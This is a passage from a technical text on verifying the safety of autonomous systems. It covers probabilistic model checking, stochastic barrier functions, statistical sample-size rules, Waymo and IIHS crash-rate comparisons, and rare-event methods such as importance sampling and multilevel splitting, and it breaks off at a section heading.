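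Reachability analysis gives every permitted disturbance the same weight, however improbable. This is a problem in the truck experiment because the sensor noise follows a bell curve, which has no largest error. If the analysis allows errors of any size, almost any collision is reachable. Engineers can cut the noise off at some maximum and prove the requirement for errors below it, or they can keep the whole curve and prove a limit on the probability of failure.

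### The probability of a collision in a Markov chain

Suppose a flight enters at most one conflict with another aircraft, and does so with probability 0.01. At each step of a conflict, the aircraft resolve it with probability 0.90, remain in conflict with probability 0.09, and collide with probability 0.01.

Let x be the probability that a conflict ends in a collision. The collision can happen at the next step, or the conflict can continue, in which case the probability of a collision is x again. So

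x = 0.01 + 0.09x,

which gives x = 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011. The probability of a collision per flight is a hundredth of that, about 0.00011.

The claim that no flight can end in a collision is false, because a flight can enter a conflict and collide at the next step. A limit of 0.001 on the probability of a collision per flight holds, but a limit of 0.0001 is exceeded by about 10 per cent. Collisions at the first step of a conflict have a probability of exactly 0.0001, which the limit would allow, but collisions later in a conflict raise the total above it.

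Probabilistic model checkers do this calculation for much larger models, with one unknown for each state. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, list PRISM and Storm among the mature tools. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, such tools mostly use value iteration because it handles large models well. Value iteration starts with a guess and repeatedly puts the latest estimate into the right-hand side of the equation to get the next one. Starting from x = 0, the estimates are 0.01, 0.0109, 0.010981, approaching 0.010989.

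These estimates approach the answer from below, so stopping too early can make a system look safer than it is. A tool that stopped after the first round would report a collision probability of 0.0001 per flight and wrongly conclude that the system meets the limit of 0.0001. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention newer variants that guarantee the accuracy of the result. If the requirement has a time limit, such as "no collision within ten steps", a fixed number of rounds gives the answer, so this problem does not arise.

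### Minimum and maximum probabilities

Now give the pilots a choice at each step of a conflict. They can climb, with the probabilities above, or turn, with worse ones:

| Action | Resolved | Still in conflict | Collision | Collision per flight if they always choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00011 |
| Turn | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00059 |

The last figure is 0.01 × 0.05/0.85. The model is now a Markov decision process, and the pilots can follow infinitely many strategies. For example, they could turn first and climb from then on, which gives a probability of about 0.00052. But Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that, for minimizing or maximizing the probability of reaching a given state, there is an optimal strategy that always makes the same choice in the same state. The pilots have a choice in only one state here, so the table already contains the minimum and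 the maximum.

Whatever the pilots do, a limit of 0.001 holds and a limit of 0.0001 fails. A limit of 0.0003 holds if they always climb and fails if they always turn, so a model checker that tests it under every strategy will reject it. If the model checker instead searches for a strategy that meets the limit, it will return "always climb", which the designer could build into the cockpit's advice.

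In every round, value iteration computes the result of each of the two actions and keeps the larger to find the maximum or the smaller to find the minimum.

### Formulas that need a memory

To find out whether a collision ever happens, the model does not need to keep track of the past. Other formulas need some memory. Suppose a rule forbids any conflict that lasts for three moments in a row:

□¬(conflict ∧ ○conflict ∧ ○○conflict).

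The state "conflict" does not record how long the conflict has lasted, so model checkers add an automaton, a small state machine that reads the trajectory and stores only what the formula requires. Here it counts consecutive moments of conflict up to three. Each state of the combined model is a pair, such as "in conflict, count 2", and the trajectory violates the rule when the count reaches 3. If the pilots always climb, the probability of a violation is 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.000081 per flight.

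This approach also works for formulas that no monitor can decide from a recording, such as the patrol drone's rule "always eventually charging". With probability 1, a trajectory of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it can never leave and then visits every state in the group infinitely often. The probability that the drone obeys the rule is therefore the probability that it ends up in a group with a charging state. For more complicated formulas, the tool applies the same reasoning to the combined model.

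*The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995) gives a method for computing the exact probability that a Markov chain satisfies an LTL formula. The running time is exponential in the length of the formula but only polynomial in the size of the chain. The method simplifies the chain and the formula together until no temporal operators are left, so it does not need an automaton.

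For models with choices, they did use automata. Deciding whether a formula holds with probability 1 under every strategy then takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula and quadratic in the size of the model. They proved that no algorithm can avoid the double exponential in the worst case, but they point out that formulas tend to be short and models large, which makes it less of an obstacle. The requirement "never collide" can be checked without an automaton.

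### Barrier functions

These calculations need a finite list of states. For continuous states with random disturbances, *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) notes that the exact probability of staying safe is generally intractable, even for simple linear systems. One common approach is to divide the states into cells and treat the cells as a finite Markov model. Another is to find a stochastic barrier function, which gives every state x a danger score B(x) that meets four conditions:

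- The score is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- It is at most γ in every starting state.
- From any safe state, the expected score after one step is at most c above the current score.

The probability of failure within T steps is then at most γ + cT.

We can see why by freezing each trajectory's score when the trajectory first becomes unsafe. The average score over all trajectories starts at no more than γ and rises by no more than c per step, so after T steps it is at most γ + cT. Each failed trajectory has a score of at least 1 and the others have scores of at least 0, so the share of failed trajectories is at most this average.

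*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) gives a small example. The state is a single number that grows by 5 per cent at each step, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and the system fails if it leaves the range from −1 to 1.

A first attempt is B(x) = x², which is at least 1 outside the safe range. At the start it is at most 0.01, so γ = 0.01. Its expected value after one step is 1.1025x² + 0.01, which exceeds x² by at most 0.1125 while the state is safe, so c = 0.1125. The probability of failure within five steps is therefore at most 0.01 + 5 × 0.1125, or about 0.57. For ten steps the bound is 1.135, which gives no information because every probability is at most 1.

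Computers can find better functions. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian used sum-of-squares optimisation, which searches among polynomials that are sums of squares and therefore never negative. With a polynomial of degree 30, they obtained γ = 0.082 and cT = 0.048 for ten steps, so the probability of failure is at most 0.13. The search took 144 seconds.

They then allowed a different function for each step, so that the functions could reflect how the danger changes as time runs out. Polynomials of degree 4 were now enough to reduce the bound to about 0.028, and the search took 0.14 seconds. The bound could not be much lower, because a system that starts at 0.1 has a probability of about 0.020 of being outside the safe range at step 10 alone.

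The system therefore meets a limit of 0.05, although the single polynomial of degree 30 could not prove it. A high bound, like an alarm in reachability analysis, does not show that the requirement fails. For a class of continuous-time systems, the difficulty is finding a suitable polynomial, because *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that one exists whenever the system meets the limit with some margin.

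### Barrier functions learned by neural networks

A neural network can represent more complicated functions than a polynomial of manageable degree, but if researchers train it only on sampled states, it may violate a condition between the samples. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) deal with this by dividing the states into cells and computing bounds on the network's output that hold throughout each cell. Training reduces the worst possible violation in every cell. If the total of these violations reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and the function is a valid proof.

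Their requirement differs slightly, because the system must reach a goal without first becoming unsafe, and there is no time limit. The score must be at most 1 at the start, at least β in every unsafe state, and falling on average wherever the system is neither at the goal nor unsafe. The probability of success is then at least 1 − 1/β, so with β = 20 it is at least 95 per cent.

Kong and colleagues also trained controllers together with their proofs. One controller had to take a model of the XV-15, an experimental NASA aircraft with tilting rotors, from near-hovering to forward flight despite random disturbances. They proved a success rate of at least 95 per cent for a model with three state variables, after about 23 hours of computing.

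The number of cells is the main obstacle. On a family of artificial test systems, proving a 95 per cent success rate took 14 seconds with two variables, 71 minutes with four and almost 32 hours with five. The five-variable proof needed about 342,000 cells.

For ten variables, they checked the conditions at a million randomly sampled states instead of on cells, and adjusted only the last layer of the network. This took about a minute and a half. The guarantee is weaker because, with a confidence of all but one in a billion, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region that contains at most 0.013 per cent of the sampling distribution. If they fail in that region, the bound on the probability of success may be wrong. The sampling did catch bad candidates, since every pre-trained network violated a condition at one or more samples before the adjustment.

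### How large a system can these methods handle?

Recent papers on barrier functions cover only systems with a few state variables. In *StochasticBarrier.jl*, Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) present a program and test it on more than 30 cases from eight systems.

| Work | Most state variables | What the result guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian | 4 | a bound on the probability of failure |
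| Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues | 6 | a bound on the probability of failure |
| Kong and colleagues, with cells | 5 | a bound on the probability of success |
| Kong and colleagues, with samples | 10 | the same bound, if the conditions also hold in the unchecked region |

A proof may also cover only a short time. One of the four-variable systems is a car described by its position, heading and speed. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian proved that it stays within its permitted states for ten steps with probability at least 0.87, but each step is 0.05 seconds, so the proof covers half a second. Their simulations gave similar probabilities, so the figure is low mostly because the test problem has heavy noise, not because the bound is loose. With a single function for all ten steps, the best lower bound they could prove was 0.12.

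Finite models grow just as quickly. Suppose a traffic scene contains six vehicles, each described by two position coordinates and a speed. If an engineer divides each of these 18 quantities into 100 levels, the model has 100^18, or 10^36, states. No computer can list them all, so the engineer has to leave out vehicles, use coarser levels or analyse parts of the scene separately.

Learned perception is hard to model because a car that steers by camera acts on images with millions of pixels, and nobody has an equation for which images a real street will produce. Engineers can replace the camera and its neural network with an assumed error in the measured positions, as in the truck experiment. The proof then covers the planning software under that assumption, but it does not show that the real camera's errors satisfy the assumption.

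The probabilities in a model are often uncertain as well. Badings (2025) observes in his doctoral thesis that many existing algorithms do not apply in this case, and develops methods that treat the probabilities as functions of unknown parameters. Chi and colleagues likewise compute an approximate formula for the result instead of a single number. In the conflict model with only the climb action, let p be the probability of a collision at each step, and keep the probability of remaining in conflict at 0.09. The probability of a collision per flight is then 0.01p/0.91, so the limit of 0.0001 holds only if p is at most 0.0091. The model used 0.01, and an engineer would need very good data to distinguish the two values.

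## How many trajectories does a probability limit need?

Statistical model checking uses repeated runs of the car, or of a simulation of it, so it works even though nobody can write equations for everything a camera will see. The engineer draws independent trajectories from the trajectory distribution, checks each one against the formula, and infers the failure probability from the number of failures, with a stated chance of error.

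The single-trajectory check labels each trajectory "acceptable" or "failure", and the basic methods use only these labels. The number of trajectories needed therefore depends on the probability limit and the chance of error, not on the size of the system. A traffic scene with 10^36 states needs no more trajectories than a drone model with three, although each trajectory may take longer to simulate.

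The trajectories have to be independent. Suppose an engineer picks 30 weather conditions at random and simulates 100 drives in each. If the weather determines whether the car fails, those 3,000 drives provide little more information than 30 independent ones. If the model contains choices of action, someone has to fix a strategy for making them before simulating the trajectories.

### When no trajectory fails

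Suppose the failure probability is actually above the limit p. The chance that n independent trajectories are all acceptable is then less than (1 − p)^n. To keep the chance of being fooled in this way at or below δ, choose n so that

(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − p).

Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − p) reverses the inequality. For a limit of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the engineer needs 2,995 trajectories without a failure.

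| Limit on the failure probability | Failure-free trajectories at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion |

The number of trajectories needed depends much more on how strict the limit is than on the confidence required. At 95 per cent confidence, a limit of p takes about 3/p trajectories. If each simulation takes a second, a limit of one in a billion takes 95 years of computing, so limits that strict call for more efficient ways of sampling rare failures.

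"95 per cent confidence" means that a system over the limit would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time, not that the system has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit. If a company tests the same unsatisfactory system ten times, and its failure probability is barely above 0.001, the chance of at least one pass is about 40 per cent, so anyone judging the result needs to know how many attempts there were.

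The truck never collided in about 2,000 simulations with random noise, so the rule puts its failure probability below about 0.0015 at 95 per cent confidence. The collisions that Warner and colleagues later found by searching do not contradict this bound.

A zero-failure test is hard on good systems. One with a failure probability of 0.0005, half of what the limit of 0.001 permits, gets through 2,995 trajectories without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. Even a system ten times better than the limit passes only 74 per cent of the time. The remedy is to allow some failures and run more trajectories:

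| Failures allowed | Trajectories needed for a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 10 | about 16,960 |

The engineer has to choose a row before starting, because moving down a row after each failure until the system passes would raise the chance of a wrong verdict above 5 per cent.

### Estimating the probability

Sometimes an engineer wants an estimate of the failure probability, not just a pass. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of trajectories that puts the observed share of failures within ε of the true probability, except with probability at most δ:

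n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, n is 18,445. Because the inequality holds whatever the true probability is, it requires more trajectories than necessary when failures are rare. An error of 0.01 is ten times the limit of 0.001, so Hoeffding's inequality can't confirm that limit from 18,445 acceptable trajectories, although the zero-failure rule requires only 2,995. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million trajectories.

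The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, is usually a better choice. Its upper end is the failure probability at which there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing as few failures as were observed, or fewer. Its lower end is the failure probability at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing as many as were observed, or more. For the earlier warehouse robot, which braked late for 12 of 10,000 obstacles, the rough calculation gave an interval of 0.05 to 0.19 per cent, while the exact Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.06 to 0.21 per cent.

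Rough calculations of that kind rely on the bell curve and can be badly wrong for rare failures. If a system's true failure probability is 0.001 and we run 1,000 trajectories, about 37 per cent of the time there will be no failures, and the bell-curve interval will run from zero to zero. A nominal 95 per cent interval therefore contains the true value at most 63 per cent of the time. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) report in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that many statistical model checkers use unsound methods, which give wrong results more often than the tools claim. An engineer who reads "95 per cent" in a tool's output should find out which interval the tool computes.

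### Stopping early

If the number of trajectories is fixed in advance, the engineer may keep simulating long after the answer is clear. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which Younes and Simmons (2006) applied to temporal-logic formulas, lets the engineer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The engineer chooses a failure probability that is good enough, say 0.0005, and one that is too high, say 0.001, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction. The test score starts at 1. A failure is twice as likely at 0.001 as at 0.0005, so each failure doubles the score. Each acceptable trajectory multiplies it by 0.999/0.9995, which lowers it very slightly. The system passes if the score falls to 1/19 and fails if it reaches 19 (0.95/0.05).

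With no failures, the system passes after 5,885 trajectories, and each failure adds about 1,385 to that number. Five failures in the first 1,000 trajectories are enough to reject it. On average, the test takes about 17,000 trajectories if the true probability is 0.0005 and about 14,000 if it is 0.001. A fixed-size test with the same error probabilities takes about 31,400. If the true probability lies between the two values, the test may give either verdict.

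The calculation must account for the stopping rule. An engineer who recomputes an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every trajectory, and stops at the first one that looks good, will be wrong more than 5 per cent of the time. Darling and Robbins developed confidence sequences for this situation. These are wider intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true probability, so the engineer can safely stop at any point. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends them to models with choices.

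Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) developed a Bayesian version, which starts from a prior distribution over the failure probability and updates it after each trajectory. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, 2,994 failure-free trajectories, one fewer than before, raise the probability that the system meets the limit of 0.001 to 95 per cent. Unlike a confidence level, this probability applies to the particular system being tested. A more optimistic prior, equivalent to having already seen 999 failure-free trajectories, reduces the number needed to 1,995, but a regulator who doesn't share that optimism has no reason to accept the smaller number.

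### Conformal prediction

Counting failures discards the margin by which each trajectory passes. Conformal prediction, a statistical tool for measuring the uncertainty of predictions, can use that margin. Suppose we draw 99 trajectories, compute the robustness of each, and sort the results. If the next trajectory comes independently from the same distribution, its robustness is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions above, below and between the sorted values (ignoring ties). Only five of those positions are below the fifth-lowest value, so the next trajectory's robustness is at least that high with probability 95 per cent. If the trajectories are aircraft encounters and the fifth-lowest value is 12 feet, the method predicts a margin of at least 12 feet for the next encounter.

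By the same reasoning, 999 trajectories are enough for a limit of 0.001, since the next one has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below all of them. That is about a third of the number the zero-failure rule requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it is an average over the next trajectory and over all the sets of 999 that the engineer might have drawn. For about 37 per cent of those sets, more than 0.1 per cent of future trajectories fall below the lowest value. Reducing this 37 per cent to 5 per cent takes 2,995 trajectories, the same number as the zero-failure rule.

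*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies conformal prediction while a system is still running, when an ordinary monitor would often return "inconclusive". A program predicts the rest of the trajectory, and past prediction errors determine the margin of error. Suppose that, 40 seconds into a flight, the program predicts a final robustness of 60 feet. In 190 of 199 earlier flights, the prediction at the same point was too high by at most 45 feet. The final robustness of this flight will be at least 15 feet with probability 95 per cent.

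That figure is also an average over flights. Suppose 90 per cent of flights are in calm air and the rest are in gusty air, and the prediction misses by more than 45 feet on 1 per cent of the calm flights and 41 per cent of the gusty ones. The average is 5 per cent, as the guarantee requires, but a pilot who can see that the air is gusty should not rely on that average.

### Reusing trajectories

Each new road layout normally requires a new set of simulations. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, avoid some of this work by building long drives out of short ones. They simulate a car separately on a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. They then combine the stored trajectories to estimate how the car would do on, for example, a straight road followed by an intersection.

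Two things have to carry over from one piece to the next: the history that affects whether the formula holds, and the state of the car. One specification forbids more than one near-stop, so a small automaton counts near-stops, and the method checks each stored intersection trajectory from every possible count. A car may also leave the straight road faster than the simulated cars entered the intersection, so the method gives more weight to intersection trajectories that start the way the previous piece tends to end.

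Pomalapally and colleagues tested the method on seven combined scenarios and four specifications, using a driving program that had not been trained to satisfy those specifications. In 15 minutes, the method produced on average 14.6 times as many trajectories as direct simulation of the combined scenarios. Its estimates were off by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. However, when the four road pieces together got only as much computing time as one direct simulation, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.038 and 0.039. The method still saves computing time by reusing one set of trajectories for all seven scenarios.

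These errors make the method look more accurate than it is, because they compare each method's 15-minute result with the same method's result from a fixed-size run (1,000 trajectories for each road piece, or 1,000 direct simulations of each combined scenario). That comparison would not reveal a bias that affects every combined estimate. Comparing the two methods' fixed-size runs with each other suggests such a bias. For the two safety specifications on the five fixed sequences of roads, the combined estimate of the probability of compliance was higher than the direct one in nine of the ten cases, by up to 0.078. With 1,000 direct simulations, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. For a steering specification, the gap reached 0.116, which Pomalapally and colleagues attribute to poor overlap between the end of one piece and the start of the next.

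Errors of a few hundredths may be acceptable early in development, when engineers want quick feedback on a system that fails a third of the time, but they are far too large for checking a limit of 0.001.

### Miles without a fatality

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to cars by treating each mile as a trial. The US road death rate at the time was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

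Less serious outcomes take far fewer miles to test. The same rule gives about 3.9 million miles for reported injuries, which occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and about 1.6 million miles for reported crashes. All these figures are minimums, because the rule assumes no failures and real cars will have some. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles.

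That is too many miles to drive before the cars go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that it could be impossible to measure their safety accurately until many are already on the road.

### What the crash records establish

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of fault. The crash counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes, and the intervals are calculated with the exact method it says it uses.

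| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles, 95% interval | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or worse | about 3 | about 58 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 |

The record bounds the injury and airbag rates tightly. The interval for serious injuries is wider, with ends that differ by a factor of 14, but even the upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate. There are so few serious cases that three more would double the rate, though it would still be far below the human one. The rate is therefore sensitive to how crashes are classified. Waymo relies on police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and leaves a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in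 time.

For rarer kinds of crash, the comparison with human drivers remains uncertain. Waymo's cars were in nine head-on collisions that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected at the human rate, and that difference could be due to chance.

The biggest gap in the evidence is on deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but passing that figure would not prove anything by itself, because their rule requires all of those miles to be free of deaths.

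In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, using the company's own mileage figures. The study counted 64 crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported them to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40).

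There were no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. But a fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes on the same kinds of road would average about 1.1 over that distance, and would have none about a third of the time. The figures for Austin are even less informative. Waymo's crash rate there was 3 per cent higher than the human one, but that result is based on two crashes.

### Which humans, and which crashes?

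An interval covers only the uncertainty due to chance. In the IIHS comparison, deciding what counts as a crash matters more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents on public roads, many of them trivial. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions and judged 25 to be clearly worth reporting to the police and 39 to be possibly so. The rate would be 0.50 crashes per million miles counting only the 25 and 7.4 counting all 372, a range far wider than any interval for chance. The higher rate is well above the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair because people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper.

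The human benchmark also varies. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use about 1.3 injury crashes. Waymo adjusts for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places. They also use a stricter standard for a Waymo injury crash, so their rates are lower for both Waymo and human drivers. Across all cities, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues find 81 per cent fewer. Agreement between different methods is good evidence that the reduction is real, although both depend on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

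One remaining shared bias is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Airbag deployments don't depend on passengers, and Waymo's reduction in them is about as large.

The mileage that the zero-failure rule requires also depends on the benchmark. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles, so about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, rather than 275 million, would be enough to show a lower rate. The 2016 figure counts deaths on all American roads, while the IIHS figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes and excludes motorways.

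Both benchmarks describe average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. As Teoh and colleagues point out, a car can crash less often than people do without being safe, and comparing it with how well a person could drive would be a different test. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes its president as saying the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

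### When the software changes

All of these calculations assume that the miles come from one system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, who says that Kalra and Paddock's inference assumes that the system and its pattern of use do not change. But Waymo's record combines many software releases. The company replies that such pooling is common in vehicle-safety research, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics.

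The pooled rate measures how much harm the whole programme has prevented so far, but it is a poor guide to the safety of the newest release. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, they would cause about two crashes with serious injuries over its first 10 million miles. The pooled rate would rise from about 0.011 to 0.018 per million miles, still 91 per cent below the human benchmark.

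The new release alone would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it beats the human rate of 0.21. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance within weeks if it didn't change the software during that time. For fatal crashes, even the lower requirement of 136 million miles is about half the total distance Waymo has driven. Waymo therefore uses other evidence, including simulations and tests of driving behaviour, to approve each release before it carries passengers.

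## How can very rare failures be measured?

A failure that is rare on the road is just as rare in a faithful simulator, although simulated miles are cheaper. With plain sampling, an engineer estimates the failure probability p by dividing the number of failures by the number of trajectories, n. As a fraction of p, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, a standard error of 10 per cent of p requires about 100 failures. If p is one in a million, that requires about 100 million trajectories, or just over three years of computing at one second each.

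### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution, the proposal, in which failures are common. Let p(x) be the probability of the disturbances x under the original model and q(x) their probability under the proposal. Each failure has weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by n, the number of samples. Under the proposal, x occurs q(x)/p(x) times as often as under the original model, and the weight cancels this factor. The estimate is therefore correct on average if the proposal can produce every possible failure.

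In the earlier aircraft encounter, the pilot fails to respond to a warning with probability 0.01. Suppose an engineer raises this probability to 0.5, simulates 1,000 encounters and counts 510 missing responses. Each missing response has the weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated probability is 510 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0102. The standard error is about 3 per cent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need 99,000 encounters to achieve the same precision.

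The reduction in the number of draws grows as failures get rarer. Suppose a disturbance follows the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails if the disturbance exceeds 4.5. The probability of failure is about 3.4 in a million. If we move the centre of the bell curve to 4.5, half of the draws are failures. The weight of a draw x is e^(10.125 − 4.5x), which is about 0.00004 at 4.5 and 0.000004 at 5. With 10,000 draws, the standard error is about 2.3 per cent of the failure probability. Plain sampling would need about 580 million draws to reach the same standard error.

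A trajectory contains many disturbances, and its weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose a sensor misses an obstacle in 5 per cent of time steps, and the proposal raises this to 50 per cent. Each miss multiplies the weight by 0.1 and each detection multiplies it by 1.9. Over 40 steps, a run with 20 misses has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. A run with two misses, which is typical of the real sensor, has a weight of about 390 million, but fewer than one in a billion runs drawn from the proposal have so few misses. If most real failures involve only a few misses, the estimate will almost always be far too low.

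Innes and Ramamoorthy had this problem with their simulated lane-changing car, whose runs last 40 steps. One of their proposals made the car fail to detect half of all obstacles and added noise to the positions of the rest. With this proposal, the estimated probability of breaking the safe-distance rule was 14 in a billion, but the car broke the rule in 0.91 per cent of 100,000 plain simulations.

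They also tried using the cross-entropy method to improve the proposal iteratively. The program simulates 250 runs, keeps the 25 with the lowest robustness, adjusts the proposal to make runs like those more probable, and repeats this ten times. For a rule against driving too slowly, the number of failures rose during training while the estimated probability of failure fell, apparently because the program had learned to produce a small set of very unlikely failures.

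Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) address the problem of long trajectories in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. Most moments of a drive don't affect whether it ends in a crash, so they remove those moments from the training data and train the surrounding traffic to act dangerously only at critical ones. At all other moments, the traffic behaves naturally and the weight does not change. They tested a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles and reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary driving.

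### The best proposal

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* that the proposal with the smallest possible error is the failure distribution, which is the original distribution restricted to failures and rescaled to sum to 1. Every draw from it is a failure, and every weight equals the failure probability, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But the rescaling requires the failure probability, which is the quantity we want to estimate.

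An approximation of the failure distribution can still be useful. In a Markov model, let v(s) be the probability of eventually failing from state s. Multiplying the probability of each possible next step by v(next state)/v(current state) gives the exact failure distribution. In the earlier aircraft conflict model, under the climb action, the conflict ends in a collision with probability 0.01/0.91, or about 0.011. The adjusted probability of a collision at the next step is therefore 0.01 × 1/0.011, or about 0.91. The probability of remaining in conflict stays at 0.09, and the probability of resolving it drops to zero.

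Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer estimate v by working backwards from collisions. They test the method on a car turning left onto a busy road, where other drivers may unexpectedly speed up, slow down, signal or change their minds about turning. Five vehicles with 900 possible states each have about 590 trillion combined states, so the method estimates v for the car and one other vehicle at a time, and a neural network combines the estimates. The method found more failures than plain sampling and the other baselines in scenes with two and five vehicles. Errors in v make a weighted estimate noisier but do not bias it, as long as every failure remains possible.

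### Multilevel splitting

Splitting leaves the disturbance probabilities alone and approaches the failure in stages, with robustness as the measure of progress:

1. Simulate 1,000 trajectories and compute the robustness of each.
2. Set a level that only the lowest 100 fall below, and discard the other 900.
3. Replace each discarded trajectory with a copy of a kept one, cut off at the first moment its robustness falls below the level. Simulate the rest of the copy with new disturbances.
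4. Repeat with a lower level each time, until the level reaches zero.

The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of trajectories that get through each level. If one trajectory in ten gets through each of six levels, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the trajectories were independent, a standard error of 10 per cent of the estimate would take about 5,400 trajectories per level, or 32,400 altogether, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The real number is higher because copied trajectories share their beginnings and so are not independent.

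The method suits "always" formulas because a copy that has fallen below the level can never rise back above it. The method also requires a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run.

Innes and Ramamoorthy combined splitting with STL to test the lane-changing car against four of the motorway rules that Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues had formalized. The only random element was the car's perception error. They fitted a model of this error to the output of a standard lidar detector on 65,500 recorded examples.

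| Rule | 100,000 plain simulations | Splitting | 250 plain simulations | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.0088 | 0.012 | 0.000007 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 0.0015 | 0 | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| Do not impede traffic | 0.0036 | 0.0047 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0.00035 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting gave estimates close to the reference values for three of the rules. For the rarest violation, its estimate was about seven times the reference value, but that reference value is based on only about five failures.

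The experiment does not show that splitting needs fewer simulations than plain sampling, which was given only 250. Each stage of splitting discarded a tenth of the trajectories, so the braking rule took roughly 1,700 full or partial simulations. Plain sampling with 1,700 full simulations would have had a standard error of about 0.0011, while the splitting estimates varied by 0.0021 over five repetitions. Splitting should have an advantage at much lower probabilities, where plain sampling finds no failures. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that efficiency is harder to compare because the number of simulations their method uses varies.

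### Sampling from the distribution of failures

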